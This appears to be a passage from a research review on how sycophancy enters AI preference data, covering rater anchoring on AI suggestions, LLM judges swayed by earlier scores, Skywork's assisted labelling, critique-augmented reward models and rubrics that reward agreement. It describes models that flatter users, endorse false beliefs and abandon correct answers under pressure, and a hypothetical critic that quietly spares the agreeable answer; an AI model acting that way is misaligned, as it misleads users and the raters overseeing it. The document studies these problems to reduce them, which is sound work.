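Anyone with the table and the rules can prove an emissions figure wrong, but there is no comparable way to prove that a remark about vaccines expresses mistrust. Choosing between the two steak answers is more like labelling the conversations, although the claim about juices can be checked. A rater picking the "better" answer must decide how much weight to give a false claim relative to warmth and good writing, often without a rule to follow.

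This makes the influence of a suggestion hard to detect. If a critic recommends the praising answer and the rater agrees, she can say she weighed both answers and preferred that one. The developer can't show from her vote that the critic misled her. The influence would appear only in a comparison with raters who saw no recommendation, which is how Schroeder and colleagues found it.

A separate question about accuracy would make the task more like the emissions experiment, but participants in that experiment missed most of the errors that required applying a rule. A rule against rewarding answers that confirm a false belief might be just as hard to follow, because the rater must first recognise that the belief is false.

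### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both warn that agreement among raters can mislead when everyone has seen the same suggestion. A shared reference answer can create the same problem.

Suppose raters choose between two answers and are right 70% of the time on their own. A model's suggestions are also right 70% of the time. Each rater adopts the suggestion in 60% of cases and otherwise judges for herself with the same 70% accuracy. She is then right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time when the suggestion is right, but only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time when it is wrong.

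| | No suggestions | Same suggestion for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 73% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 73% |

With suggested labels, individual raters do no worse and agree more, but their majority vote is less accurate. Without suggestions, raters who got the answer right often outvote one who made a mistake. When raters see the same suggestion, many of them make the same mistake.

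Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula for this loss of information. If N raters work in groups of n, and judgments within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. In the steak-sized example above, the correlation is 0.36, so five raters provide about as much information as two independent ones. They hypothesize a different cause, that stressful work may change what raters reward, and don't measure it, but the arithmetic applies to any shared influence. They add that more raters won't remove a bias in one direction, even if the raters are independent.

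An experiment on hiring suggests that people can readily adopt an AI system's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants by race. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people showed little bias without recommendations but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. Raters might adopt an AI critic's preference for agreeable answers in the same way.

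### Judging first and seeing the help afterwards

Others besides Tufano and colleagues have suggested that people should judge first and see the help afterwards. The usual reference for this idea is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), although they credit earlier studies with the finding that people decide better when the AI's recommendation comes second. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

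In two groups, people saw the suggestion at once, and one of these groups also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Three other designs tried to make people think harder:

- People decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. The pooled result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from having people decide first. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. Raters paid to get through many comparisons might not welcome the extra step.

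In *First Impressions* (2026), people read user reviews and an AI summary, then reported their attitude and their intention to buy. The summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Reading other material first therefore seems to weaken the influence of AI text. The study does not show whether this order improves accuracy, because the opinions had no right answer. Participants also did not have to commit to a judgment before reading the summary.

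Making a judgment first does not necessarily protect people from wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and time pressure increased its influence.

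Giving the AI that much weight may be reasonable, since it is sensible to average two independent estimates if they are equally good. The study is a weak test of the remedy because the experts may have forgotten their first answers during the two-week gap. It also had no group that saw the AI's estimate without having judged the images before.

A recorded first judgment also shows how much the help changed each person's judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after AI advice, which researchers call a judge–advisor design. The critic would also not influence the first votes, so a majority vote could still benefit from independent errors.

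For agreeable errors, judging first has two weaknesses. A rater who believes the steak myth will vote for the praising answer, and once she has voted, she may defend her choice against a correct reference answer. She has also already read the user's confident statement of the false belief. If that statement swayed her, delaying the critique won't help, because she read it before her first vote.

### Automated judges that see an earlier score

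Developers can't avoid anchoring by replacing human raters with models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from values below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight gave lower average scores than they did without this information. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, neither of which is among the newest models.

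The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 real messages that people had sorted into three categories. On messages that an earlier model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 chose the correct label 21.6% of the time when it was not shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. On a second set, showing it a wrong label changed 17 of 167 judgments that had been correct. Telling the model to disregard earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on this second set but did not reduce the shift in a separate test with numerical scores.

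The prompts also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the earlier score or label may not explain the whole effect. Still, a developer who wants a model to check a rater's vote for the praising steak answer would be safest leaving that vote out of the prompt.

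## Preference data labelled with AI help, and the models trained on it

Developers collect ratings to train models, so help for raters matters only if it changes what the trained model does. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to assisted and unassisted raters, train one chatbot on each group's ratings, and count how often each chatbot agrees with users' mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this test by comparing reward models trained on labels people made with different amounts of help, but they did not report any measure of sycophancy.

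### What Skywork's annotators could use

The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public collections. Each pair already had a label marking the better answer, and the team wanted to find and correct the bad labels. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, checked part of the data and took between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

Before an annotator judged a pair of answers, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, which qualities a user would want in an answer, and how to choose between the two. Annotators could also use search engines and language models such as GPT-4o. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a model run any code. They could not leave the judgment entirely to a model.

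To save time, Liu and colleagues often had a model mark each answer to an objective question as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. In Google DeepMind's experiment, seeing a model's verdict led raters to follow its mistakes. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their annotators accepted a wrong verdict.

An annotator comparing the two steak answers would have had to look up whether searing holds in juices, which directly addresses a lack of knowledge. The notes might also have influenced an annotator who knew the fact but liked the praise, because they described what to reward. Whether they helped would depend on whether the model had written that good answers are "accurate" or "encouraging".

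### How human labels guided the automatic ones

People could check only a small part of the data, so the team used their labels to steer language models. They repeated three steps over eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on labels made by language models, and test it on the pairs that people had labelled.
2. For each of those pairs, fetch similar unlabelled ones. If the reward model had chosen wrongly, fetch eight. Otherwise fetch 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gave to the human choice.
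3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The team fetched one similar pair when the reward model gave the human choice a probability of 0.9, and four when the probability was 0.55. They therefore fetched more pairs for the kinds of question on which the reward model was weak.

In a later stage, language models and reward models decided, without people, which of the remaining labels to keep. The final training set had 26 million pairs, of which people had fully checked fewer than 500,000. Each human judgment, even a mistaken one, could influence many other labels. If annotators had approved the steak answer that offered praise, that choice might have served as an example when language models labelled pairs about other kitchen myths.

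The annotators also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those where they couldn't tell which answer was better. They would probably have kept the steak question but might have dropped the user's quarrel with her sister, so their labels may provide less guidance on social forms of agreement.

### What the human stage added

To find out which kind of help mattered, the researchers had the same annotators label three sets of pairs under three conditions. They then trained a reward model on each set combined with the same starting data.

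| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | – |
| From people who saw only the conversation and the answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| From people who also saw the model-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| From people who had the notes, search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three sets may have differed slightly in quality, since reward models trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unassisted labels could therefore be noise, and the notes' advantage of 0.7 points is barely larger than that initial difference. The full set of tools beat the notes alone by 2.1 points, which is less likely to be noise.

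This is good evidence that helping annotators can improve a reward model. It doesn't show which kind of help made the difference, because search, language models and the detailed rules for using them were introduced together. Annotators may have labelled better because they read sources, or because they adopted the verdict of a model that was usually right.

Language models did worse without people. In a separate comparison, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, a version without human guidance reached 74.2 and the guided version reached 79.0. Also reversing labels judged to be wrong brought the guided version to 83.0.

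The researchers also checked how often different methods reproduced their final human labels. On objective questions, people without language models matched the labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and language models with human examples 93%. But people had made the final labels with the help of language models, so this comparison favours methods that use them. Similarly, in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored better against labels it had influenced. The benchmark scores are better evidence because their answer keys didn't come from this labelling process.

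### Sycophancy in the finished reward models

Liu and colleagues used seven benchmarks covering general preferences, correctness, safety and resistance to stylistic bias, and describe none of them as a test of sycophancy. The most relevant result comes from hard test pairs in which the worse answer has the better style. On these, the strongest model trained on the 26 million pairs alone chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. It should therefore choose well-written but false answers less often. But the test pairs vary the style of an answer, not whether it agrees with the user's beliefs.

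*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found that sycophancy persists. So the large-scale assisted labelling used for the Skywork models did not eliminate the bias. It may still have reduced it, but the only way to find out is to test a matching reward model trained on unassisted labels.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove several biases after training. They compared a reward model's internal activity on answers with and without a feature such as wordiness, and subtracted the difference. This reduced biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers, but they class sycophancy among the biases that are hard to correct this simply, probably because agreeing is often right and a reward model can't discard everything connected with it.

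They also found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. A polite correction that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but" might therefore score lower than confident praise of the steak tip, even with a reward model that otherwise favours true answers. Some newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, penalised length so much that they could favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Labelling meant to reduce sycophancy could overcorrect in the same way and reward a chatbot for contradicting users who are right.

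### Critiques given to the reward model

Researchers can also give critiques to the reward model instead of the rater. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 pairs of answers on which people had already voted. A language model wrote a critique of each answer, and the researchers added it to the end of that answer. They then trained a reward model to score the answer and critique together. New answers also received a critique before the reward model scored them.

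Good critiques improved reward models built on weak starting models, but poor critiques could make them worse. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models scored from 0 to 1, by 0.16 for one such model and 0.14 for another. On reasoning questions, the first model scored 0.55 without critiques, 0.75 with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, and 0.43 with critiques by a small model, Llama 2 7B.

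The researchers estimate that one preference pair with a strong critique is worth about 40 without, because training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than training on 200,000 pairs without any. But the benefit of critiques from a weaker model, Command R+, had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. A starting model already trained on a lot of preference data gained little from critiques or did worse with them.

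These results show that a reward model can use critiques, but the model learned to predict votes from people who had not read any. If people had tended to vote for warm answers that repeat myths, the reward model could learn to give an answer a higher score when a critique correctly notes that it repeats a myth about steak. The critique makes the error easier to detect, but the votes still determine whether the error lowers the score. Ye and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward models, and their benchmarks did not single out answers that agree with a user's mistake.

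### Changing the judge that selects answers

Sharma and colleagues turned the preference model used to train Claude 2 into a second judge, meant to favour truthful answers. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest.

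When choosing from up to 32 answers, the ordinary judge consistently picked more sycophantic ones than the judge prompted for truthfulness. But its picks still showed less of two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy than randomly chosen answers did, so a biased judge can improve a chatbot that is even more biased.

A harder test used the 266 misconceptions previously shown to raters. A chatbot instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary judge still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer reduced this to about 25%. The judge prompted for truthfulness did somewhat better than the ordinary one, but the improvement was much smaller than with the ideal judge.

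Even the ideal judge failed when the chatbot had written no truthful answer. If each answer has a probability q of being truthful, then

probability of at least one truthful answer among N = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

The chance that at least one of 4,096 answers is truthful is 98% if the chatbot writes a truthful answer one time in 1,000, but only 34% if it does so one time in 10,000. In the second case, better judging usually can't help because there is no truthful answer to select.

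The added exchange contained no facts about any misconception, yet its instruction changed some of the preference model's choices. The model must therefore have had some information about truth that it did not fully use in normal scoring, like a rater who can tell that the steak tip is false but rewards the praise anyway. The remaining gap may come from missing knowledge, or from an instruction too weak to outweigh other features.

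The comparison is only indirect evidence about assisted raters. People may not respond to an instruction the way a preference model does, and nobody in the test received a reference answer, a source or a critique. Selecting among finished answers is also different from training a chatbot on the judge's scores.

### How much better votes could change

The effect of better votes also depends on how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, adopting a user's opinions, and flattering users who describe personal conflicts.

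Before preference training, the models were trained to predict text and then to imitate example answers. After those two stages, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average across all nine rose by only about 0.3 points.

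For these models, replacing biased votes with neutral ones would have removed little sycophancy. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the text and example answers that models learn from before preference training. But Sharma and colleagues note that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and argue that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. Assisted raters may therefore need to favour correction consistently, on enough questions where the user is wrong, rather than just stop favouring agreement.

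### Judges told to value support

AI help can also make votes worse if the AI shares the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest lean toward agreement in preference data. They also tested whether an automated judge's instructions can create such a lean. They chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

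For each value, a paired rubric stressed the opposite. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each of the 40 rubrics. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, a judge scored them, and training encouraged or discouraged each answer in proportion to

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

If the judge gives three corrections a score of 7.0 and one agreeing answer 7.4, the agreeing answer's normalized score is 1.73. It would be the same if the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When nothing else separates the answers, a judge's slight bias toward agreement can therefore have as much influence as a strong one.

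After 1,000 steps, models trained on the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, and by the end the models trained on supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values. Models trained on a neutral rubric did so in 37.89% of cases, so about two thirds of the final difference came from the supportive rubrics increasing inappropriate agreement and one third from the opposite rubrics reducing it.

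The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched 3,602 values for those most likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The researchers used a single small model and warn against treating the result as an estimate for deployed systems. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to agree from instructions that don't mention agreement. Skywork's notes could carry the same risk, since a model also wrote the list of qualities that annotators should look for, although people checked and edited the notes on the pairs they labelled.

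### A critic that spares the agreeable answer

The rubric experiment had no human raters and no critiques, so applying its findings to a rater's assistant is an inference. Suppose a critic model reads the cookbook user's message along with both answers. If training has made it favor supportive answers, it might criticize the correction as curt and list no faults in the praise. The rater would see one true objection to the better answer and none to the worse one. Checking the critique would not protect her, because everything in it is accurate. Tests that count false objections would not detect the problem either.

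This would be one of the new biases that McAleese and colleagues warned critics might introduce. A rater who doesn't know about searing could take the critic's silence as a sign that the praising answer is sound, and one who knows but likes the praise could use it to justify her choice.

Models have changed their assessments to suit users in closely related tasks. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, all from 2023 or earlier, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it.

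Newer models differ widely in how far their stated confidence in a claim moves with the user's stance. *Pander Score* (2026) measures this, and its results for leading models in ordinary conversation range from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. All 18 models tested became much more likely to go along with a doubtful claim when the user gave them a task. The cookbook user does this when she asks for help with wording and takes the claim for granted. A model with a low score may be a safer critic, but the score comes from replies to users, and a model could behave differently when it judges someone else's reply.

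### Hiding the user's opinion from the critic

If the critic's bias comes from seeing the user's belief, a developer could withhold it. For example, the critic would get the question "Does searing seal in a steak's juices?" without the user's confident statement that it does.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when picking up food. Without the user's opinion, the model answered "no" in 14 of 15 attempts. When the user added that not tipping was wrong, it answered "yes" in 4 of 5. Removing an opinion can therefore change the model's judgment, but a single case chosen to illustrate sycophancy doesn't show how often this would happen. It also doesn't show whether the judgment would be more accurate, because the tipping question has no reference answer.

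The developer could also keep the opinion but hide whose it is. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, in which a model first judges a post by an unspecified person and later replies to the same post as a message from the user. The difference between its two positions indicates how far it adapts to the person it is addressing. The developer could run the same comparison on a critic before raters see its critiques.

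Other information about the user may also need to be removed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. These models were answering users rather than criticising answers, but a critic that receives the full conversation history might be influenced in the same way.

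A critic that isn't shown the user's opinion can't point out that an answer confirms a false belief. The answers may also reveal the opinion, for instance by opening with "You're right about the crust". A developer could avoid both problems by using two models. The first would check only the claim about searing, without seeing the user's message or the answers. The second would receive the first model's finding and the whole conversation, and point out where each answer accepts or corrects the claim. The second model could still soften its comments, but the rater could compare them with the first model's written finding.

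None of these experiments gave raters critiques from a critic that had not seen the user's opinion, so the benefit to raters remains a conjecture. A trial could use the same pairs of answers and randomly assign raters to critiques written with or without knowledge of the opinion. It would need to count how often each critic objects to the agreeing answer as well as how the raters vote, since a rater who prefers the praise may vote the same way even after reading a fairer critique. Hiding the opinion also wouldn't help if the critic had learned the steak myth from its training data.
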